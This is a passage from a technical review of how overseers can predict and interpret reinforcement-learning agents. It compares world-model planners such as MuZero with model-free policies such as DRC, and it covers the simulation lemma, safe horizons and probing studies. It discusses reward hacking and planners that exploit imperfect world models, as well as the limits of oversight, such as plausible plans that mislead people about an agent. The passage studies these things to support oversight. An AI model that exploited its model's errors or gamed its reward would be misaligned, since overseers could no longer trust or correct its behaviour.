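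Narrow agents may contain much less recoverable information about their environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that policies optimal for only one reward function do not contain full information about the environment. Many reactive policies in use are of this kind, since their developers trained them for a single task.

### How errors in a model accumulate

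A planner's model is available without querying the planner, but it will contain errors. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard result on how much these errors matter. It bounds how far a model's estimate of a policy's value can be from the true value.

Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If two outcomes have true probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent and the model predicts 69 and 31, the distance is 0.01. Suppose also that the model predicts rewards perfectly and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. No policy can then earn a discounted total greater than the effective horizon, h = 1/(1−γ). By the lemma, the model's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most h(h−1)δ.

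This limit soon becomes useless. With an effective horizon of 100 and δ = 0.01, it is 99, when the largest possible error is 100. With δ = 0.05, it is 495. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this happens because the usual proof counts a further share δ of the probability as wrong at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. The model and reality agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability after one step and at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. With δ = 0.01, that minimum is about 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100.

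Lobel and Parr's corrected limit divides the old one by 1 + (h−1)δ, which reduces the 99 to about 50 and the 495 to about 83. No smaller limit is possible, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. A planner can lose up to twice this amount compared with the best policy, since its model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the policy the planner chooses.

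### Why imperfect models are exploitable

The simulation lemma limits the size of a model's errors, but a planner's choices depend on how the model ranks the options. A planner whose model overrates every route by five points will still pick the right one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it predicts that one will do better when the other actually will. For example, a model is exploitable if it correctly predicts 8 points for a road but predicts 9 for a route through a yard that would actually earn 3.

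This definition is broader than the usual meaning of the term. It requires only that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly, even if both are poor and no planner would choose either.

The theorem says that a world model and reality form an exploitable pair on any set of policies that contains an open subset, with two exceptions. An open subset contains some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. One exception is the trivial case, in which all the policies score the same under the model or in reality. The other is when the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically. An imperfect model can be equivalent to reality if its errors don't affect reward, as when it mispredicts the colour of passing cars. (Researchers have a related notion, value equivalence, for models that agree about value without agreeing about everything else.)

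A small model error can be enough to produce a wrongly ranked pair of policies. Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable numbers, its probability of crossing the yard on dry days and on wet days. Close to the current policy, the true score rises by 3 points per unit of the dry-day probability and by 1 point per unit of the wet-day probability. The model has the correct figure for dry days but uses 1.2 for wet days. If the wet-day probability rises by 0.1 and the dry-day probability falls by 0.037, the model predicts a gain of 0.12 − 0.111 = 0.009, but the true score falls by 0.011. The model therefore wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one.

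The same step works whenever the direction of steepest improvement differs between the model and reality, because some adjustment to the policy will then raise one score and lower the other. It fails only if the two directions match at every policy in the open subset. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so a match on a small region extends to all policies. The model must then rank every policy correctly, which is the equivalent case.

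The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It applies most directly to an agent like Dreamer, whose actor adjusts its action probabilities using a world model. A planner that compares 500 fixed action sequences chooses from a finite set, where a wrongly ranked pair is possible but not inevitable.

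The paper's results on finite sets seem less discouraging than its presentation suggests. They show that no general guarantee against exploitation carries over from the theory of reward hacking, but the counterexample is a task in which every possible world model ranks the three available policies correctly. This rules out the particular guarantee sought in the paper, which required a model that ranked the policies differently without reversing any pair, but it gives no reason to think that finite sets are dangerous.

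Reward hacking has a matching definition, which Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves both inevitability results from the same theorem, since each concerns two ways of scoring policies that disagree about a pair. It also shows that, for any exploitable pair of models, there is a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. The converse is false. For example, a reward for pressing a red button and a reward for pressing a blue one are hackable, but if the reward depends only on which button the robot presses, no error in the world model can change the ranking.

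A planner with an imperfect model and an imperfect objective is vulnerable to both model exploitation and reward hacking, whereas a model-free policy like IMPALA's is vulnerable only to reward hacking.

### The safe horizon

Many wrongly ranked pairs are harmless, like the one in the yard example, where the scores differed by about a hundredth of a point. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. Using Lobel and Parr's limit, the paper derives the longest effective horizon at which this can't happen:

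H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

If the model ranks one policy above another by more than ε when the other is actually better by more than ε, its errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if the limit on each error is ε or less. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps, so making the model 100 times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. An agent with an effective horizon of 333 steps, like MuZero's in Atari, would need δ to be about 0.000009.

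The safe horizon grows slowly partly because ε is fixed. One point is about 9 per cent of the largest possible total at a horizon of 11 steps, but only 1 per cent at 101. If an overseer tolerated errors of 10 per cent of the largest total, the same limit would give a safe horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. So whether planning far ahead looks feasible depends a good deal on which errors the overseer considers serious.

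A simple example shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. A robot earns 1 point per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. In reality, the red button is safe and the blue button carries a 1 per cent risk of breakdown at each step, but the model has them the wrong way round, so a robot that plans with it always presses blue. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, always pressing red earns 11 points and always pressing blue earns 10, a loss of exactly 1 point. At 100 steps, red earns 100 points and blue about 50, so the loss grows to about 50.

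Most models will produce smaller reversals than the formula allows. The paper gives two exploitable examples in a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversal was 0.66 points in the first, where the formula allowed 8.79, and 4.35 in the second, where it allowed 8.52. Beyond the safe horizon the guarantee no longer holds, but a planner won't necessarily find a harmful reversal. Experiments are needed to measure how often planners do so in practice.

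The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions, and δ is the worst-case error over all of them. One badly modelled corner of a warehouse determines δ for the whole building, even if the robot never goes there. If the model is completely wrong about that corner, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. An overseer can't measure the error in states that nobody has visited, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

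Total variation distance also ignores how far off a wrong prediction is. If the robot always stops in one square of a grid and the model always predicts an adjacent square, the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted another building. The formula would allow almost no planning with such a model, even if a one-square error made no difference to the deliveries.

The same limits apply to an auditor who extracts a world model from a reactive policy and uses it to compare plans. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, each action had at most five possible results, and the smallest average error in the estimated probabilities was 0.031. Five errors of that size give a total variation distance of about 0.08. Even if no state had a larger distance, the safe horizon for ε = 1 would be less than five steps.

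## Experiments on predicting what an agent will do next

A bound on a model's errors is weak evidence of how well an overseer can forecast a particular agent. Chung and colleagues measured this directly by training four agents on Sokoban and then training separate networks to predict each one. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with other agents or games, so any conclusions depend heavily on this one study.

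Chung and colleagues trained four agents, MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA, for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker both search a learned world model, but MuZero follows a hand-written search procedure, while Thinker learns how to search. The researchers then recorded up to 50,000 more steps to train the predictor and 10,000 to test it. From the current board and action, the predictor predicted either the agent's next five actions or whether the agent would step on a tile marked in blue, which had no effect on the reward.

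Chung and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual world model with Thinker's, which predicts the picture of the board. They also penalized the model for any difference between the predicted picture and the real one. This made it represent things that don't affect the reward, including the blue tile.

### Reading the agent's plans

| Agent | What the predictor also received | Effect on predicting actions | Effect on predicting the tile |
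|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | Large gain, from 40 to 87 per cent | Large gain |
| Thinker | All its rollouts | Similar to MuZero's | Large gain |
| DRC | Its hidden states | Moderate gain | None |
| IMPALA | The last convolutional layer's activations | Small to moderate gain | None |

MuZero's figures are for predicting all five actions correctly, with 50,000 steps of training data. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83 to 97 per cent. Some of the remaining errors presumably come from MuZero changing its plan when it searches again.

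The 40 per cent matters too. Without its plan, MuZero was hard to predict, even though it was planning all along.

The gains for DRC and IMPALA may arise because their activations contain something like a plan, or just because the activations are easier to learn from than a picture of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* supports the first explanation for DRC, with evidence that it plans internally. The explanation for IMPALA's gain is less clear. Chung and colleagues call this gain moderate in their paper but minimal in their slides, where they also say that the gains match how much each type of agent plans.

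Neither network's activations helped with predictions about the tile, probably because the tile doesn't affect the agent's reward and so the agent has no reason to track it. The predictor did slightly better when it received the output of all three blocks of IMPALA's network instead of only the last. The earlier layers probably encode where the tile is, and the later ones discard that information.

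Chung and colleagues see an advantage for explicit planners when the reward leaves out something important, because designers can still train the world model to predict it, and it will then show up in the plans. This is a fair point, but designers could also train a reactive network to predict the tile's position as a side task. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so part of the planners' lead on the tile may come from the extra training rather than from planning.

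### Running the agent in a simulator

An overseer can also predict an agent's actions by running a copy of it in a simulator. Chung and colleagues did this for DRC and IMPALA, using a separately trained world model that neither agent used to act. At each of five steps, the policy chose an action and the world model predicted the next board, which the policy then used to choose its next action. The predictor received this simulated run as extra input.

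Given a simulated run of the agent in a learned model of Sokoban, the predictor did better on DRC and IMPALA than it had on MuZero and Thinker using their plans, both for actions and for the tile. The learned model was so accurate that the simulated run was almost the same as the real one.

The result shows the difference between an agent having a world model and its overseer having one, which are often conflated in arguments for planners. A reactive policy has no plan to read, but an overseer with a copy of the policy and a good simulator may be able to predict its actions without one.

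Chung and colleagues didn't run the planners in the simulator, so their results don't show that reactive policies are more predictable than planners. A planner looks ahead at every simulated step, so predicting five steps of its behaviour takes a model that can run for ten, and they limited every method to five. Simulating a planner also takes more computation. MuZero took 100 steps through its search tree for each decision, so five decisions would take about 500, whereas IMPALA needs five passes through its network. An overseer with enough computing power might well predict MuZero better by simulating it than from its plan.

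Plans and simulations also give an overseer different information. Suppose a delivery robot plans a route through a locked door because its world model wrongly shows the door as open. An overseer who reads the plan learns that the robot will head for the door, but may believe that it will get through. An overseer with an accurate simulator sees the robot reach the door and turn back. An overseer needs both to see that the robot is mistaken about the door.

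A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised the same issue about a method for showing what an agent expects to happen. The reviewer asked what the method offered beyond simulating the agent, "which is a pretty easy thing to do". The reviewer accepted that the agent's expectations could differ from what would happen, but wanted more evidence that this difference matters in realistic cases.

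### When the world model is poor

Simulation is easy in Sokoban because the rules are simple and fixed. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in three settings that made an accurate world model hard to learn:

- **A small model.** They cut the channels in the recurrent part of the model from 128 to 32. In one example, the small model predicted that the player would push a box through a wall, and the blue tile vanished from its predictions.
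- **Random inaction.** The environment replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing. The model could predict only one outcome per action, and the player gradually faded from the predicted pictures.
- **Hidden position.** The screen showed the player up to one step away from its true position. In the model's predictions, the player disappeared completely.

When the world model or simulator was worse, accuracy at predicting actions generally fell less for the planners, where the predictor was given their plans, than for DRC and IMPALA, where it was given a simulated run. A planner acts on its own model, so its plan can be a good guide to its actions even when the plan is wrong about the world. Search can also work with inaccurate predicted images as long as the predicted rewards and values are about right. A reactive policy in a bad simulator receives boards unlike any in its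 training, such as one with no player on it, and may take actions it would never take in the real game.

For predictions about the tile, plans did better in some cases and simulation in others. If the world model no longer tracks the tile, the agent's next five moves aren't enough to predict whether one of them lands on it. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since overseers usually care more about the effects of an agent's actions than about the actions themselves.

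Simulation also started from a higher accuracy, so a method whose accuracy fell less was not necessarily more accurate than simulation. Actions sometimes randomly fail to take effect, which limits any method that makes a single forecast. The chance that five actions in a row all take effect is only 24 per cent.

The degraded settings also changed the agents. A smaller model made MuZero's and Thinker's planning less reliable but barely changed how DRC and IMPALA played, because those two agents don't use the model. All four agents played badly when the position was hidden. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each type per setting, compared with three in the main experiment, so some of the differences may be due to variation between training runs.

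All four agents also took their most probable action every time. Many agents choose partly at random, which limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If an agent takes its most probable action 90 per cent of the time, even someone who knows its policy perfectly will predict five actions in a row correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

### Simulators for real robots

Since 2025, robotics researchers have put a lot of work into helping overseers predict how well a robot will perform. Testing on real hardware is slow, so they run the robot's policy inside a learned video simulator and count how often it succeeds. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Success rates over many simulated attempts are useful for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but less useful for deciding whether to stop one in the next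 few seconds.

The best simulators now predict policies' real success rates well. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on four tasks and found a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other simulators. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and its simulator also broadly reproduced the ways each policy failed.

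However, the errors tend to be optimistic. A simulator trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of missed grasps, so it may show the object rising even when the gripper misses. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both simulators it tested made tasks look easier than they were.

A simulator can have a high correlation and still overestimate how often a failing policy succeeds. Before Wang and colleagues added failed attempts to the training data, their simulator already had a correlation of 0.93, but the line fitted to its results gave a success rate of about 18 per cent for a policy that always failed. Adding the failures raised the correlation only to 0.95, but cut that rate to about 11 per cent. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar improvement, with the average error in predicted success rates falling from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Mistaking failure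 for success is the error that matters most for an overseer who mainly wants to know when a robot will fail.

Realistic images are a poor sign that a simulator can be trusted. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 simulated segments, chained into full attempts of about 20 to 30 segments each. The models whose predictions stayed faithful to the robot's actions over a long run best matched real outcomes. The paper's scoring system has a separate grade for videos that look stable and convincing but end in the wrong result.

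Reducing computation can also change how a simulator ranks policies. Many video models generate each prediction by removing noise over several passes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two passes, some simulators ranked the robot policy Octo above another, OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. Chung and colleagues found something similar with degraded models, but here the overseer may have deliberately chosen the model that uses less computation.

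### Do people predict better when they see a plan?

Chung and colleagues used a neural network as the predictor. It could learn how an agent's plans relate to its actions from 50,000 examples, far more than a human overseer will usually have seen.

The clearest human test involved a robot arm that planned its whole movement in advance. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether the arm would hit blocks on a table. They were right 60 per cent of the time when they watched the arm move with no plan displayed, 66 per cent when a monitor showed the plan, and 76 per cent when a headset drew the plan over the real table. The difference between the first two could be chance. How the plan was displayed seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was displayed. Everyone did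 the task without a plan first, though, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

*Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) had people assemble a chair alongside a robot. Those who saw the robot's intended movements in a headset collided with it less often and were more inclined to help it, but they finished no faster.

Designers can also make the plans easier to predict. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes a planner that favors action sequences whose later steps a person can guess after seeing the first few. The resulting plan may be slightly less efficient.

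People can also learn to predict agents that show them no plan. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to describe an agent's behaviour. People who read the description had 4 to 18 times better odds of predicting the next action than people given no explanation or a simpler one, depending on the comparison. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) showed people recordings of a policy starting from various situations. They then identified its behaviour in a new setting 36 per cent of the time, compared with 4 and 15 per cent for people who saw other selections of recordings. Each group had only ten people.

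Predicting the next action may be the wrong test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and that someone who can predict each action may still not understand their purpose.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in Ms. Pac-Man. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, including what it did next, were right 53 per cent of the time. Those who saw a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps scored 35 per cent, mostly because only one goal, losing a life quickly, had negative rewards. Two explanations that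 covered only the next action led to scores of 29 and 23 per cent. Information about the future evidently helps, but these agents had no world model, and the most helpful explanation was a recording of past behaviour rather than a plan.

World models have helped people more when they were trying to find out why an agent failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. About half also saw generated images of how the world would have had to look for the robot to act correctly. Those who saw the images identified the cause 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the others. The robot was based on Dreamer, which doesn't search when it acts, so a world model can help an overseer even when the agent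 isn't using it to plan. However, the researchers deliberately made the robot brittle, and more capable agents may fail in less obvious ways.

Reading a full search tree takes more effort. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for a strategy game that looked only two moves ahead, yet each decision could involve 3,000 predicted end states. Five people who had worked on the system spent about four hours looking through trees from games it had lost. They found clear errors, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. The study had no comparison group, and someone who had not built the agent would probably have found the trees harder to check.

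A plan can also make people more confident than they should be. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people do everyday tasks, such as booking flights, with a language-model agent that wrote out its plan before acting. Involving people in planning and execution helped fix mistakes but didn't align their trust with whether the agent was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled participants. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model revised it, even though they were no better at judging whether it was correct.

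Studies of self-driving cars often measure passengers' trust instead of how accurately they predict the car's behavior. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which showing passengers the car's planned path increased their trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased their mental load. Greater trust is useful only if the car is reliable, and a passenger reassured by the displayed path may be slower to notice when the car is about to make a mistake.

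## Studies of what can be read inside planners and policies

Some researchers have looked inside networks not designed to plan, to find out whether plans can be read from them and whether the agents act on those plans. Others have examined explicit world models to see whether their contents resemble the world.

### Plans inside DRC

Researchers have studied internal plans most closely in DRC, the Sokoban agent with no world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues assumed that a Sokoban plan would have to record, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained probes to read these directions from the network's activations at each square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it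 could hardly have solved the puzzle itself, and probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse.

When the readings are drawn on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the route first follows an obvious but blocked path, then switches to a longer one that works. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes matched its later actions more closely.

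To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They altered the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. If the agent plans with this information, it should now take the long route and still solve the level. At the last of the network's three layers, this worked in 98.8 per cent of tests on the player's route and 80.6 per cent on a box's route.

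Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8 per cent of tests for the player and 4.1 per cent for boxes. The figure for the player is an average over five random vectors with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one of them must have worked more than 60 per cent of the time. Disturbing the right squares may sometimes be enough to divert the player, so the result for boxes is more convincing.

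Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on another DRC network, using difficult levels instead of handmade ones and trying to change individual moves throughout the game. Their probe for boxes predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Altering the activations it read changed the agent's move as intended 49 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent if success meant that at least one of the three other directions worked. Their probe for the player's movements also predicted fairly well, but altering the activations it read had the intended effect only 7 per cent of the time, or 20.7 per cent by the looser measure.

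### Why a probe can predict without finding the cause

A probe can rely on a signal that predicts a behaviour but doesn't cause it, because training rewards the use of anything correlated with the behaviour. Similarly, the indicator light on a delivery robot predicts that it will turn left, but switching the light on by hand won't turn the robot.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that this had happened in DRC. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan directly. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the player will push a box right from that square. The earlier probes had drawn on these channels but also on others that were merely correlated with them. Directly changing the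 channels for the player's movements changed the agent's action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent using the probe. For boxes the gap was small, with 86.3 per cent using the channels and 82.5 per cent using the probe.

Even 53.2 per cent looks low for something that is supposed to be the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the channels for the player matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the figure also includes cases where it is.

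They also tested whether the network relies on these channels to store its plan. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Resetting the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because resetting a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

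### How DRC builds a path

DRC updates each square's numbers from those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Because the path channels have clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out from these weights how a plan forms:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Going straight has stronger weights than turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
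3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which erases the failed stretch and lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one large level, the network extended a path backward from the target, straight through a junction and eventually into a wall. Negative numbers then spread from the wall back to the junction, and the path took the other branch and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed path and planned straight through the wall.

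The weights that extend a path encode where a push will move a box, so model-free training has produced part of a world model. It is less clear whether DRC compares complete plans by value, as MuZero does. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search explicitly. According to the later paper, the path channels themselves work as a rough value, since targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the strongest path wins.

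If that is right, the value differs slightly from the reward used in training. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not register length. DRC usually takes the shorter path because that path has fewer squares to fill in and so connects first. When the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the one that was 13 squares long over the one that was seven. An auditor who assumed that the network compared path lengths would predict its choice correctly in most ordinary levels but not in this one.

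Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers correct a fault. DRC was trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger boards its long paths faded before they connected. It could not solve one zigzag level at sizes above 15 by 15. After the researchers increased the relevant weights by 20 per cent, without retraining, it solved the level at sizes up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

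This is an unusually complete account of a neural network, but the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found the same main structures in four more DRC networks. However, Sokoban is a favourable case because the game and the network are both laid out as grids, so a plan can appear as a map.

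### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally runs a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only its policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. A probe could read the player's next move, the one after the opponent's reply, from the policy network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

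They then replaced the activations on the square where that later move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Doing the same on the most influential square other than the altered square and the square of the first move would have cut it only to about 37 per cent. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

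### What MuZero's world model contains

MuZero's explicit world model has to predict rewards, values and good moves but doesn't have to depict the world, so it may not be easier to read than either of these networks.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) introduced the theory behind this, called value equivalence. Suppose a function v gives every state a score. For a given policy, the Bellman update of a state is the expected value of r + γv(s′), the next reward plus the discounted score of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and functions if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

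Suppose a delivery robot takes a faulty lift that stops at floor 1 half the time and at floor 3 half the time. Floors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the robot. The ride itself gives no reward, so the correct update is 5γ. A model that always predicts floor 2 also gives 5γ. The robot can use this model to decide whether to take the lift, but an overseer who reads the rollouts will expect the robot to arrive at floor 2, where the lift never stops.

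The error would show up if the model also had to work for a second function that scored the floors 0, 8 and 10, because the model would give 8γ instead of the correct 5γ. Grimm shows that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. Designers have a reason to stop well short of that. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a model trained for value equivalence can outperform one with the same limited capacity trained in the usual way, because it can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task.

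He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero achieves even this. They trained 80 agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout, and compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total it actually earned. Predictions were very accurate for the next few steps, but the errors grew as the sequences got longer, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy.

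The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. This is a problem for auditors, who often want to know why an agent did not do something else. If the delivery robot nearly always drives across the flower bed, its model has had little training on the path around it. The rollout for that path may score badly because the path is slow or because the model predicts it incorrectly.

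MuZero normally avoids the worst of these errors because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions. In one experiment, He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated every action as equally promising. They also estimated outcomes from rollouts instead of the value network. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. An overseer who wants MuZero to find plans unlike its usual ones may therefore be relying on the least accurate part of its model.

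### Turning hidden states into pictures

Designers can make a world model easier to read by adding a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images of the game. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the hidden states MuZero predicts lie in a completely different region from those it computes from real observations, because nothing in its training forces the two to match. A decoder trained on only one kind of state could therefore misread the other.

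The alternative is to train the decoder and the world model together, penalizing inaccurate pictures much as Chung and colleagues did. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that this made MuZero's model more faithful and left its performance about the same. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues used joint training for two board games and three Atari games, and also found little overall effect on the quality of play.

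The decoded pictures were good in the board games for the first few predicted steps and blurred by the twentieth. They were worse in the Atari games, where small moving objects often smeared or vanished. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the decoder could not show the ball even when the model was only encoding the current screen. MuZero played Breakout competently, so its hidden states presumably contained something about the ball that the decoder missed. The ball takes up so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects a score based on the whole image.

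Some states in MuZero's search tree were impossible. In Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, the search put stones on occupied points and continued after one side had already won. The decoded boards became blurry for these states, which would at least warn an overseer. MuZero's estimate of who would win stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game, so the search could still use these states.

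*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Of the three, only Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, and LeWM is a model of the JEPA type that LeCun favours. The researchers gave each model a recorded series of actions and compared the hidden states it predicted with those it computed from the real observations. None of the three followed the real dynamics faithfully.

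In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) then built a model for this purpose. It learns to predict its own hidden states up to 40 steps ahead. In the table, agreement is the share of variation in the real hidden states that the predictions account for after one second, averaged over the three tasks. Task scores are out of 1,000.

| Model | Agreement | Pendulum | Reacher (robot arm) | CartPole |
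|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (better version) | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

Dreamer's lead over the other two older models suggests that reconstruction helps, although the three differ in many other ways. The comparison also favours world2vec because the test data came from random actions, like world2vec's training data, whereas Dreamer and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour. If He and colleagues' finding about MuZero also applies to Dreamer and TD-MPC2, those two models would be less accurate on random actions than on their own. LeWM did much better on a test its developers had designed, reaching 82 per cent of nearby goals with the robot arm.

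World2vec shows that a fairly small model can be both faithful and useful for planning, but its failure on CartPole is a large exception. Even a faithful model could need a decoder before a person could read it.

A world model's predictions can be wrong even when the present state can be read from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner a perfect representation of CartPole and added random errors only to the predicted changes. Probes still read the current state perfectly, but the agreement of the rollouts and the planner's score both fell.

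### Whether the agent acts on the plan it shows

Even an accurate, readable rollout may not be the reason for an agent's action. MuZero and world2vec's controller search again every step or every few steps, so the later part of a displayed plan is only a forecast of their later actions.

It is also misleading to speak of MuZero as having a single plan, because its search chooses between actions by averaging over many continuations. Suppose it tries action A 30 times, with an average result of 0.60, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.55. The display shows the most promising line that begins with A, which accounts for three of the 30 tries and scores 0.9. Without those three tries, A would still average 0.57, so the search would still choose A. Guei and colleagues found that averaging also helps MuZero cope with a poor model. In Go, some estimates are too high and others too low, so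 the errors partly cancel.

The predicted states may matter less than the networks that accompany them. In Breakout, the complete MuZero agent did better than its policy network alone, but this advantage disappeared when He and colleagues replaced the value network with rollouts in the world model. Most of the benefit of planning in that game probably came from the value network, which gives a score but no explanation. By contrast, world2vec has no policy network or learned value. It ranks action sequences only by how close the predicted states come to a goal, so its good scores on the pendulum and robot arm must come from the rollouts.

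Plans inside a model-free network can also fail to determine its behaviour. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but finally chose another. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was still working in these puzzles. A probe could read the player's later move in the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

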